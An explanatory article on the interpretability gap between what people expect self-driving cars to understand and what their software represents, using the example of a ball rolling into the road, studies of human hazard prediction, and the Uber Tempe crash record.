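# The interpretability gap in self-driving cars: how people and machines read the same street differently

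## How people and self-driving cars read a street

The interpretability gap in self-driving cars is the difference between what people expect a car to understand about a scene and what its software represents and acts on. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow it, while the software may register only a small object in the way. Such differences surprise passengers and other road users. They also cause problems for regulators, because a car can work exactly as designed and still do something no attentive person would do.

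The self-driving cars discussed here have an automated driving system, meaning sensors and software that do all the driving within set limits, usually a particular area and particular conditions. If something breaks, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control differ because a person has to watch the road the whole time. The best-known driverless cars are robotaxis. In autumn 2026, the newsletter Understanding Robots reported in *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had a fleet of around 4,000 cars and Amazon's Zoox had about 100. Tesla had registered 578 vehicles for its service in Texas, including 158 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

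### One street, three jobs

Suppose vehicles are parked along the right-hand kerb of a narrow residential street, and one of them, a van, sticks out into the lane. A cyclist ahead of the car is riding towards the van, and a plastic bag is drifting across the road. A person driving here can tell almost without thinking that the cyclist will swing out to pass the van, that the bag does not matter, and that someone may be behind the van unloading it.

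Engineers usually divide the work of self-driving software into three steps: perception finds the people and objects around the car, prediction forecasts how they will move, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. Waymo (2020) described its system under those headings in a safety report.

A self-driving car starts by measuring the street with its sensors. Lidar measures distance and shape by timing laser pulses as they bounce off surfaces. Cameras capture colour and lettering, and radar measures speed and keeps working in rain and fog. Waymo combines all three with a detailed map prepared in advance. Tesla's Cybercab uses neither lidar nor radar, the Romanian news site Gândul reported in *Elon Musk promite să inunde un întreg oraș cu robotaxiuri fără volan*.

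Out of these measurements the software builds a list of objects. Waymo has published little about the exact form of its list, but Autoware, an open-source driving system, documents its own. For each object it stores an identifier, the probability that the object exists at all, a class with a confidence level, position, velocity, acceleration, shape and forecast paths. For this street the records would come out roughly like this:

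| Object | What the software stores | What a person adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parked van | Class "truck", position, dimensions, speed zero | Someone may be unloading it |
| Cyclist | Class "bicycle", position, size, speed, forecast paths | She has to get round the van and has not looked behind her |
| Plastic bag | Class "unknown", or only a patch of points; position and rough size | It is empty and the wind is carrying it |

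The class comes from a fixed list of twelve in ROS's *ObjectClassification* (ROS is a common toolkit for building robot software). Seven are kinds of road user, from car to pedestrian, one is for animals, and one is for "unknown". The other three describe how an object affects the car's own path: it is a hazard, the car can safely drive over it (a leaf, for example), or the car can drive under it (an overpass). The list therefore carries a little meaning, but no class or field records why an object is there or what it implies about anything else on the street.

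Prediction then works on the list. Autoware's *map_based_prediction* describes an older module that does this in the simplest way. The module matches each car to a lane on the map, then uses the car's sideways speed and its distance from the lane markings to assign probabilities to staying in lane, moving left and moving right. It predicts that a pedestrian will walk in a straight line, except near a crosswalk, where it adds paths to the other side. The module assumes that everything keeps a constant speed. These rules would not predict the cyclist swinging out round the van. Forecasters that learn from recorded traffic can do better. Jalopnik's *This Is What a State-of-the-Art Self-Driving Car 'Sees' Versus What You See* describes almost the same scene, in which a Waymo test minivan forecast that a cyclist would move into its lane to get round a trailer parked in the bike lane.

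The planning system uses all of this to choose a trajectory. Waymo's planner leaves extra room for cyclists and stays out of other drivers' blind spots, so on this street it would probably hang back and let the cyclist go around the van. Deciding how it should respond to the bag is harder than it looks.

### Road users and generic obstacles

The bag is unlikely to get a proper forecast. Autoware's newer, learned forecaster publishes paths only for the classes an engineer has listed in its settings. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the paper that introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, defines a forecasting task for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Focusing on road users makes sense because they are going somewhere, and lanes and crosswalks are very useful for predicting their paths, whereas a lane map doesn't help predict where the wind will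 blow a bag.

Loose objects are also rare in the data. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) counted the labels in the training images of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, and found 202,947 cars, 135,870 pedestrians and 5,491 "road objects", a category that combines debris with things people push or pull. That is about 37 cars for every road object. The study excluded animals because they appeared so rarely. Simulated data can be even narrower. *nuCarla* (2025), a dataset from the driving simulator CARLA, has six classes of road user and includes them only when they are travelling, so it leaves out parked vehicles and people sitting or lying down. It also omits cones and barriers because its makers found no consistent way to place them.

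A network trained on a fixed set of classes may miss an object outside that set, or report it with high confidence as one of the classes it knows (*Detecting What Matters*, 2025). Engineers therefore add a catch-all, the generic obstacle, which is an object that the software avoids without knowing or using its class. In Autoware's *Perception* specification, the planner receives classified objects, a separate cloud of points that the car must steer clear of or stop for, and a grid that marks blind spots. Research datasets have the same catch-all under other names. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) sorts occupied space into eight classes, one of which is "generic object". *DriveOSS* (2026) counts anything outside its 19 known classes as an anomaly if it lies on or right beside the drivable surface, so a bin on the far pavement does not count.

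This works well enough for avoiding collisions, since a car does not have to identify a fallen object to stop for it. But the planner may be unable to tell a bag from a rock of the same size. *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling* (2025) gave a simulated car explicit facts about size and material to help it tell such objects apart. When another car blocked the next lane, the simulated car made an emergency stop for a plastic chair and a shopping cart and drove straight on at the other thirteen obstacles. The facts did not cover everything, and when the car hit a garden gnome, the gnome lodged underneath and the car nearly left its lane.

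A car that can identify materials still needs to work out what one thing implies about another. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case where all the cars ahead slow down and steer away from something, perhaps an animal, that the car's own detector has not recognised. A person would infer an obstruction at once. Kimbrell and colleagues added a separate commonsense reasoner to make this inference, and in simulation it corrected the detector's mistakes.

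In Apperceptive's *Computer vision is badly defined*, a vision scientist who used to build such systems traces the problem to how the field defines success. The piece argues that engineers train networks on questions with one right answer, such as whether an image contains a bus, because they can score the answers. Much of what people act on in traffic has no agreed answer. For example, two good drivers may disagree about whether a cyclist looks as if she is about to pull out.

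### Separate modules and single networks

Autoware is a modular system, in which separate programs do separate jobs and pass along lists that an engineer can read. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, call this design "somewhat interpretable" but also describe its faults. People chose the contents of the lists by hand, and nobody has shown that these are the best choices for driving. The design works poorly in situations its makers did not foresee, and an error in perception carries over into prediction and planning.

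The alternative is a single end-to-end neural network that takes in camera images and outputs steering and speed. It typically learns from recordings of human driving, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether "plastic bag" should be a category. If the drivers in the recordings rolled over bags and braked for rocks, the network could in principle learn the difference, but nobody can look up whether it did.

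The largest robotaxi fleet sits between these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses the sensor data into objects, and beside it a slower vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. The slower model is there for scenes whose meaning goes beyond their geometry. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle: the lane past it may be physically clear, yet the model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. A third component forecasts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it. The language model has a limited part in this. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes its output as "hints" and calls such models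 too slow for real-time control. (Some other driving models go further and produce a reasoning trace, a text stating why they are about to act.)

Tesla and the British company Wayve present their systems as single networks. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the old modular code was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that both camps exaggerate their differences. Strictly, "end-to-end" describes a way of training in which corrections flow back through the whole system, and Waymo trains its components that way too. Wayve's own diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system", which seems somewhat like a module.

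In early self-driving systems, a programmer decided what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Newer systems learn what to record during training and store it as a string of numbers. For a pedestrian, those numbers might encode the position of the head and limbs, which drivers use to guess whether someone is about to step out. A modern robotaxi may therefore represent more than any published list of classes suggests, though it is hard to tell how much more, even with access to the system's internals.

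### The gap and the inside of the network

Researchers mostly use "interpretability" for that last difficulty, reading a neural network. Zablocki and colleagues divide it into transparency, where people can directly follow how a model works, and explanations constructed afterwards, which may be convincing without accurately describing what the network did. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) observed in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that most of this literature deals with single neurons or networks, and only a handful of studies examine a whole system such as a car.

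The interpretability gap differs from readability because one side of it is a person's expectation. A system can be fully readable and still have a wide gap. For example, anyone can inspect Autoware's twelve classes and see that none of them stands for "a child may be following this". Conversely, a network that nobody can read might have a small gap if it behaves just as people expect, at least in the situations people had tried.

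Engineers face both problems when they want to know why a car behaved well or badly. If they cannot read the network, they have to probe it, for example by deleting something from a scene and seeing what changes. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing a seemingly irrelevant road user can drastically change a model's forecasts. Its own analysis found that only a few of the surrounding road users improved a forecast, while many made it worse. On the street with the van, the forecast for the cyclist might depend on a pedestrian half a block behind her. No passenger would guess that, and watching the car handle the street correctly a hundred times would not reveal it.

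### Three forms of mismatch

Sometimes a self-driving car detects something but doesn't respond to it as a person would. A US recall notice for Waymo cars, quoted by Yanko Design, concerned software that could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. The slowing suggests that the sensors had detected something, and Yanko Design also attributes the fault to the decision rather than the sensing. A person would know to stay out of a flooded road, and the software failed to reach that conclusion. In other cases, the software misses the object itself. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) shows a test scene in which a car stands partly in the lane with a person at its open trunk. On its first pass, the software overlooks the car and keeps the same speed.

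The car can also react to something people ignore. In another scene from *Check Your Blind Spots*, the detector draws one oversized box around several distant vehicles, and the planner brakes hard for it. When that part of the image is examined more closely, each vehicle gets its own box and there is no longer a reason to brake. To a passenger, this is a false alarm, with nothing on the road to explain the braking.

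In the remaining form, people misjudge what the car will do. A reporter for Understanding Robots was riding in a Zoox when it reached a portable road sign blocking the right lane. The vehicle, which is the same at both ends, reversed for about 100 feet, changed lanes and continued. There were no cars nearby and the manoeuvre did no harm, but an experienced driver would presumably have changed lanes well before the sign. People can also misjudge the car by trusting it too much. In 2012 Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, tested a freeway system that needed a person ready to take over at a moment's notice, and found that its test drivers relied on the system too much and stopped watching the road carefully.

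People can also expect too little of the car, which in several respects perceives more than they do. Waymo's sensors continuously cover the full circle around the vehicle, out to about 300 metres, and its microphones pick up sirens hundreds of feet away. Lidar can detect a pedestrian a block away on an unlit street, according to Waymo (2021), and can help establish that a stop sign is only a reflection in a shop window. The software also keeps track of a vehicle that has disappeared behind a truck. These strengths help prevent crashes. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than an average human driver over the same distance, depending on the severity measured, across more than 170 million driverless miles to the end of 2025. The interpretability gap can still be wide, because an average over millions of miles reveals little about how a car treats one unusual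 scene.

Waymo describes its cars slowing down at blind bends, a habit close to human caution. The car slows because part of the road is out of its sensors' view. That is a simpler reason than a driver has for slowing when something visible hints at who might be there.

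## The ball in the road

The best-known hint of this kind is a ball in the road. Driving instructors teach learners to slow down for it even before they can see a child. The ball is a cue, a visible sign that an unseen danger is more likely (psychologists call it a hazard precursor). The child, out of sight behind a parked car, is a hidden hazard. Anticipation means slowing or moving over because of the cue, before the danger comes into view.

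### A lesson for learner drivers

DrivingTests.co.nz, a New Zealand site for learner drivers, has a multiple-choice question in which a ball bounces into the road ahead of a driver passing a line of parked cars. The right answer is to slow down and be ready to stop, though the explanation recommends stopping until the driver is sure the road is safe. The wrong answers include swerving round the ball and keeping going because it won't matter if the ball hits the car. Both would be reasonable if the ball were the only hazard.

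A driving examiner tells a longer version of the story in Safe Driving for Life's *How to read the road for hidden dangers* (2021), a British guide for new drivers. Years earlier, as an instructor, the examiner was taking a pupil through a housing estate when a ball bounced out of a garden. The instructor predicted that a child would follow, and the pupil was unfazed when a boy ran across. The instructor then warned that the boy would run back, and he did, directly in front of the car. The pupil was amazed and said he would never have thought of that.

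The examiner puts this down to a list of "things that will probably happen", built up over decades of driving. The list also includes less famous signs than the ball. When a pedestrian closes the passenger door of a parked car, the car is often about to pull out, and a cyclist who checks over her right shoulder is usually about to move right. In 1977, before the examiner had built up this list, an instructor called the future examiner's anticipation very poor.

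The ball was part of the discussion of self-driving cars by 2012, when KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research used it in *Self-driving cars* as an example of what sensors and artificial intelligence could not yet handle. They had interviewed more than 25 technologists, executives and officials for the report. A person combines memories with what they see and might expect a child to follow the ball, but the software of the time could not make that kind of inference. Christian Schumacher of the parts maker Continental told them that the algorithms would "need to replace over 16 years of human learning". Americans start to drive at about 16, so Schumacher was presumably counting everything a person learns in childhood, including what children do when they lose a ball.

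KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research hoped to make up for such weaknesses by combining sensors with radio links that would let cars warn each other of dangers. They conceded that pedestrians and obstructions would not be on the network. A child chasing a ball has no transmitter, so the driver or the car's software would still have to infer from the ball that a child might follow.

The example has barely changed since. *Planning Automated Driving with Accident Experience Referencing and Common-sense Inferencing* (2023) uses a football and a boy. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses a ball and a child to illustrate social common sense, which it lists among the key challenges for driving systems.

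### Predicting what happens next

Psychologists have tested how well drivers make inferences like expecting a child to follow a ball into the road. The results suggest that not every driver would expect the child, though people who bring up the ball tend to assume that any driver would.

Learner drivers in the UK have had to pass a hazard perception test since 2002. They watch clips from the driver's viewpoint and press a button when they see a hazard developing, with up to five points for an early press. Crundall and Kroll write in *Prediction and perception of hazards in professional drivers* that, six years after the test began, a government-sponsored team reported that it had significantly reduced certain types of collision. But a late press is hard to interpret, because the driver may have missed the cue or may have spotted it at once and not thought it dangerous enough to report. Someone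 who presses for an unrelated reason can also score full points if the timing happens to be right.

In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (2016), Crundall tried to isolate prediction. Each clip cut to a black screen just before the hazard appeared, and the viewer had to name the source of the hazard, say where it was and predict what would happen next. Each answer earned up to two points. Clips without a hazard discouraged guessing.

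The black screen matters. In earlier research, freezing the last frame instead of hiding it removed the difference between experienced and inexperienced drivers. Crundall's explanation is that a frozen picture gives everyone time to find the cue. Experienced drivers seem to have an advantage because they look at the right part of the street while everything is still moving.

Crundall ran three experiments, with these overall scores:

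| Experiment | Drivers | What Crundall varied | Experienced drivers' score | Novices' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Length of the clip | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| 2 | 42 | How early the clip stopped | 79.9% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 30 | Whether the source of the hazard was visible beforehand | 81.6% | 59.6% |

The "experienced" drivers were students who had held a licence for about 3.5 to 6.5 years on average, so a few years of driving were enough to make a large difference. In the first experiment, scores were lower on clips of about 44 seconds than on clips of about 24 seconds. The drop was mostly among novices, though the evidence for that was marginal.

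For the second experiment, Crundall made three versions of each clip. The latest stopped immediately before the hazard, and the earliest stopped about 1.25 seconds sooner, when the cue had only just appeared. Across both groups, the average score fell from 88.1 per cent on the latest version to 56.9 per cent on the earliest. Viewers' confidence fell much less, from 4.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. Drivers were generally overconfident, especially novices.

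The third experiment is the closest to the ball example. In ten of its clips, the future hazard was in plain view beforehand, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who then stepped into the road. In another ten, something usually hid the hazard, as when a pedestrian came out from behind a parked bus or a car reversed out of a driveway hidden by parked vehicles. Experienced drivers did about equally well on both. Novices did much worse when they had to infer the hazard from its surroundings, and this accounted for most of the difference between the groups.

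A ball in the road, with a child behind a parked car, is a hidden hazard because the driver can see the ball but not the child. It may well be easier to predict than a person walking out from behind a parked bus, since the ball moves and catches the eye, though none of the clips that Crundall describes contains a ball. The novices all had 16 years of human learning and knew that people walk out from behind buses, but they still often failed to predict it from the driver's seat.

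Watching more examples does not necessarily fix this. In *The effects of repetitive presentation of specific hazards on eye movements* (2019), Kahana-Levy, Shavitzky-Golkin and colleagues tracked the eyes of 82 drivers in Israel, 47 of whom were 17 or 18 and had been driving for about six months. Some of these young drivers watched the same hazard clips repeatedly, mixed in with other clips, without being told where to look. With repetition, they looked more at the visible hazards but showed no learning curve for the hidden ones. The training still helped them look at hazards earlier in a new set of clips than untrained young drivers did.

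Even professional drivers differ in how well they read the road. Crundall and Kroll filmed from fire engines on emergency training runs and tested 64 fire-engine drivers and 20 ordinary drivers. The button-press test separated only the ordinary drivers from the fire crews. A prediction test with four possible answers also separated crew members who reported few or minor collisions from those with worse records, although both groups had been driving for decades. The safer drivers' eye movements suggested that they were better at prioritizing the cues that mattered.

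A passenger who thinks any driver would have expected the child is comparing the car with an alert driver who has learned to use cues like the ball. Many drivers would not have expected the child. This doesn't excuse a car that fails to anticipate, but it means the human side of the interpretability gap is partly an ideal.

### The ball inside the software

Suppose a football rolls out from between two parked cars, 25 metres ahead of a self-driving car doing 25 mph. In a modular system like Autoware, perception has to detect the ball first. A football is small and gives the lidar few points, but a modern robotaxi would probably detect it at this distance. Autoware has no class for balls, so it would treat the ball as a generic obstacle, probably either as an object with the class "unknown" or as a patch in the cloud of points that the car must avoid.

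Prediction adds little here. A learned forecaster may output no path for an object of unknown class, and a simple one would extend the ball's current motion in a straight line. The planner then checks whether the ball will be in the way when the car gets there. If the ball is rolling at 3 metres per second, it crosses a 3-metre lane in one second, while the car needs more than two seconds to cover the 25 metres. The ball will have left the lane by then, so on this information the correct plan is to continue at 25 mph.

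The software found the ball, forecast its path correctly and avoided hitting it, so nothing malfunctioned. It did not account for the child because no sensor had detected one and nothing in its record of the ball indicated one.

If the ball had stopped in the middle of the lane, the same software would have braked for it, and the car would have been going slowly when the child ran out. A passenger would probably have been impressed. With this design, the child's safety depends partly on how hard someone kicked the ball.

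An end-to-end network might slow down if the drivers in its training recordings slowed down for balls. But those drivers might also have slowed for the parked cars or the narrow road, and the network could have learned to slow down for one of those instead.

### Where the child could come in

An engineer who wanted the software to allow for the child could write a rule, train a network on examples, mark risky places on the map, or have the software raise its estimate of the chance that someone is hidden nearby.

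Rules are the oldest approach. By 2005, researchers were encoding links such as the one between a stopped bus and a child emerging (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*). The 2023 system with the football and the boy similarly relies on rules of thumb, defensive-driving advice and safety principles that people enter by hand. An advantage of such rules is that anyone can read them and see why the car slowed down.

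But a rule about balls needs a detector that can recognise a ball, and it has to specify when it starts and stops applying. A ball that has just shot out from between parked cars means something different from one that has been lying in the gutter since yesterday. If the rule stopped applying once the child had crossed, the car would speed up just as the boy in the examiner's story ran back. Someone then has to write another rule for the passenger door, and more for other situations. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) used logic rules about traffic lights and obstacles to check a vision model's classifications. The rules were accurate on the images they applied to, but the improvement to the whole system depended heavily on how many such images there were.

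A network could instead learn the association from examples that show both the cue and what came next, but these are rare in ordinary driving data. Liu and colleagues collected 523 scenarios from public videos, existing datasets and their own recordings, and marked when the cue appeared and when the hazard became visible. The median interval was 1.63 seconds. The largest group, with 153 scenarios, involves a road user in a blind spot whose presence the driver could guess from the road or from someone else's reaction.

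They then trained seven vision-language models on these scenarios and tested them on clips that ended before the hazard appeared. Another AI model graded the answers from 0 to 1, using the experts' annotations as a reference. Training apparently improved the models' ability to recommend caution much more than their ability to identify the hidden hazard. Scores for recommending a sensible action rose from 0.27–0.60 to 0.77–0.83, while scores for identifying the hazard rose from 0.22–0.36 to 0.27–0.45. On avoiding invented or unsupported hazards, the best model scored only 0.26.

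These were small models, with one to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. When Liu and colleagues inspected low-scoring answers from one of the trained models, the most common fault, found in 80.6 per cent of them, was mixing up where road users were or what they were doing. Even when a driving model identifies a hazard, it can leave its path unchanged, a problem that *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) investigates.

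A map of risky places is much easier to make. The New Zealand site tells learners to take care near playgrounds and sports fields, and around schools from 8 to 9 am and 3 to 4 pm on weekdays in term time. Any car with a detailed map could store those places and hours and slow down for them before a ball appeared, if someone kept the information up to date. But the map wouldn't help on an ordinary residential street, where a ball rolling out of a front garden may be the only warning that children are playing there.

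The remaining option is to treat the ball as evidence. The software already has to keep track of the areas its sensors cannot see. It could give each gap between parked cars a small probability that a child is about to run out of it, and raise that probability when a ball appears. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of the increase:

odds after the ball = odds before × (chance of a ball if a child is there ÷ chance of a ball if no child is there)

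Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child is there before the ball appears, and a ball is 200 times more likely to roll out if there is a child than if there isn't. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.) Once the ball appears, the chance of a child rises to about 1 in 6. The planner can then choose a speed at which the car could stop in time, much as it would for a blind bend.

This method can incorporate the others, since a map of schools can supply the starting odds and a trained network can estimate the ratio. Its weakness is that it requires knowing how often balls roll out with nobody behind them. The scenarios that Liu and colleagues collected cannot supply that figure, because every one ends in a collision or near-collision. Without it, the car may be far too cautious, and slowing for every ball causes problems for passengers and the traffic behind.

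### Nine metres of warning

A self-driving car reacts faster than a person, so it might seem that it could do without anticipation and simply brake when the child appears. Whether that works depends on the distance. Let *v* be the car's speed, *t* the delay before it starts to brake, *a* its deceleration and *d* the distance to the child. Then:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

If that is longer than *d*, the car hits the child. Its speed at that moment is:

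impact speed = √(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*))

The second formula holds if the car starts braking before it reaches the child. Otherwise, the car hits the child at its original speed.

Suppose the child appears 9 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second. The self-driving car starts to brake after 0.3 seconds and a human driver after 1 second. Braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. These values are assumed and do not describe any particular car or person. The self-driving car covers 3.4 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 5.6 metres to slow down, and it hits the child at about 15 mph. The human driver would cover 11.2 metres in the first second, and so hits the child before braking.

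Now suppose that each had already slowed to 15 mph because of the ball:

| Speed when the child appears | Self-driving car, 0.3 s delay | Human driver, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at about 15 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops about 3.8 m short | Hits at about 8 mph |

The car, which reacts quickly but ignores the ball, hits the child nearly twice as fast as the human, who reacts slowly but takes notice of it. Even with no delay at all, a car would need 8.9 of the 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, so faster reactions offer almost no further gain. The human figure is also slightly pessimistic, because someone already watching for a child will probably brake sooner. With a half-second delay, a driver doing 15 mph would stop about 2.4 metres short of the child.

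A car that reacts faster needs to anticipate less. To stop within 9 metres, the human driver with a one-second delay could be going no faster than about 14 mph. The self-driving car could be going nearly 21 mph, so it has to slow by only a little over 4 mph in advance.

The self-driving car also has more time to slow down. Liu and colleagues measured a median of 1.63 seconds between a cue and the visible hazard, which is a rough guide to how long after the ball the child appears. After its delay, the car has 1.33 seconds left, and gentle braking of about 1.4 metres per second squared would slow it to 21 mph. The human driver has 0.63 seconds left, and even full braking would only just bring the speed down to 15 mph in that time. A self-driving car that understood the ball could therefore be safer than an attentive person and barely disturb its passengers.

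That depends on how long the car takes to understand the scene. On data-centre hardware, one of the models that Liu and colleagues trained took 1.49 seconds to write out its full reasoning, and a larger one took 2.35 seconds. The smaller model would finish just before the child appeared and the larger one afterwards. Asking only for an action, without the reasoning, saved about a third of a second. A rule or a map lookup would take almost no time by comparison, so the methods fast enough here are mostly those that cover the fewest situations.

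### What real cars have done

Companies have published little about balls but more about children. In October 2015 Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, invited employees' families to stand around its parked cars in Halloween costumes, to give the sensors and software practice at recognising children of different shapes and sizes. According to Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015), engineers taught the cars to drive more cautiously around children because they may suddenly dart across the road and are "easily obscured behind parked cars". Korosec (2015) reported in *Google’s Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* that the fleet had only 48 vehicles on public streets, in California and Texas.

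The extra caution began when the sensors detected a child. This improves on treating all pedestrians alike, and it would help with a child who ran out, crossed the road and then turned back. It would not help with a child the sensors had not yet detected, even though Google's engineers clearly knew that parked cars hide children. Four years later, Waymo (2019) similarly said that its cars drove more conservatively around children because the company expected them to behave less predictably than adults. Neither statement mentions a ball or any other sign that an unseen child might be near.

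In June 2025 Waymo posted a video that almost matches the textbook case. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* describes two small dogs chasing a ball into the street and two children chasing the dogs. Parked vehicles block much of the view at the side of the road. The robotaxi detects the first dog, brakes suddenly and avoids hitting it. CleanTechnica's writer thought a human driver might well not have seen the dog in time.

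The car drove well, but the video can't settle whether it anticipated the children. A dog running into the lane is reason enough to brake, so the car would have been moving slowly or stopped when the children arrived whether or not its software expected them, and the video would look much the same. The sudden braking fits a reaction to the dog slightly better, because a car that had taken the ball as a warning might have started slowing earlier and more gently. This is weak evidence, though, since the ball and the dog may have come out almost together and left no time for gentle braking.

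Waymo's visualisation of the scene doesn't help much either, because the sensors had already detected the dogs and people it draws in such impressive detail. It would be more useful to know whether the car began to slow when only the ball was visible, and whether it stayed slow after the dogs had cleared the lane but before the children appeared. Waymo also chose to publish this clip, so it isn't evidence of how often its cars manage this.

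The chipmaker Nvidia has made the most direct company statement about a ball in the road. In January 2026 it launched Alpamayo, a family of open driving models that take in camera images and reason step by step about what might happen next. According to The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026), Nvidia described a vehicle that could see a ball roll onto the road, infer that a child may follow, slow down and prepare to stop. KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research had called almost exactly this ability out of reach in 2012.

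Nvidia was describing the technology's purpose, and nobody appears to have published a test in which a ball rolls out alone in front of a driverless car. Nvidia also presented Alpamayo as a "teacher" that runs in the cloud, with smaller versions eventually going into the cars. Even if the large model infers that a child may follow the ball, someone will still have to check that the smaller one does so within the second or two before the child appears.

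## Two crashes where the car misread a pedestrian: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

In two well-known crashes, the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian well before the car hit her. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, 5.6 seconds after first detecting her. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi had been tracking her for about 35 seconds by then. It ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her still underneath.

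Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. The crashes are still worth studying because investigators published detailed records, of a kind companies seldom release, showing moment by moment how the software represented each pedestrian.

### How Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue shortly before 10 pm, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. It carried a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. This table condenses the record in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*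 (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | No |
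| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Yes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Yes |

Uber's system used the class "other" for unknown objects, its version of the generic obstacle. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted a path across the road, although she was crossing the whole time.

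A witness would have seen a woman walking a bicycle across the street and could have guessed that she would soon reach the right-hand lane. At night and from a distance, the witness might have been unsure at first what she was. But someone who mistakes a shape for a car and then sees that it is a person with a bicycle still remembers which way the shape was moving. When Uber's software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier movement to predict its path.

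### Why a new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its usual goal and its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's class. For example, the software normally assumed that a vehicle in a lane would drive along that lane. It calculated an object's actual speed and direction from the tracking history, which required at least two positions.

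Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her history. That left it with one position and no speed, so it usually forecast that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted a little longer, the software forecast that she would move, but in the wrong direction. It assumed that anything it labelled a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would follow the lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car when she was walking towards its path.

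The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other". It treated them as static and disregarded them unless they were directly in the way. When Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as "other" and planned to steer to the right of her, which made sense only if she was standing still. She was walking from left to right, so the car would have moved towards the place she was heading for.

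The design also gave pedestrians no goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. The software could still forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if it kept detecting her and classifying her as a pedestrian. With neither a stable label nor a crossing goal, it could not forecast her path correctly. In one passage the NTSB attributes even the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk, but elsewhere it treats the label and the goal as separate problems.

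Uber knew that people crossed there and in similar places. It trained its safety drivers for pedestrians like Herzberg but did not design its software to account for them. The drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The central reservation beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross. A driver who knew the road might have treated the bricks as a cue that people could be crossing.

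### One second without braking

The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. As designed, it then delayed braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car didn't warn the safety driver when the delay began.

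After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

It is tempting to blame the delay for most of this, but another setting mattered too. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would have needed more than a second to reach full force. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking immediately under those limits would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30 to 35 mph. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, and with that setting the same calculation gives a little over 20 mph. (These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes themselves.)

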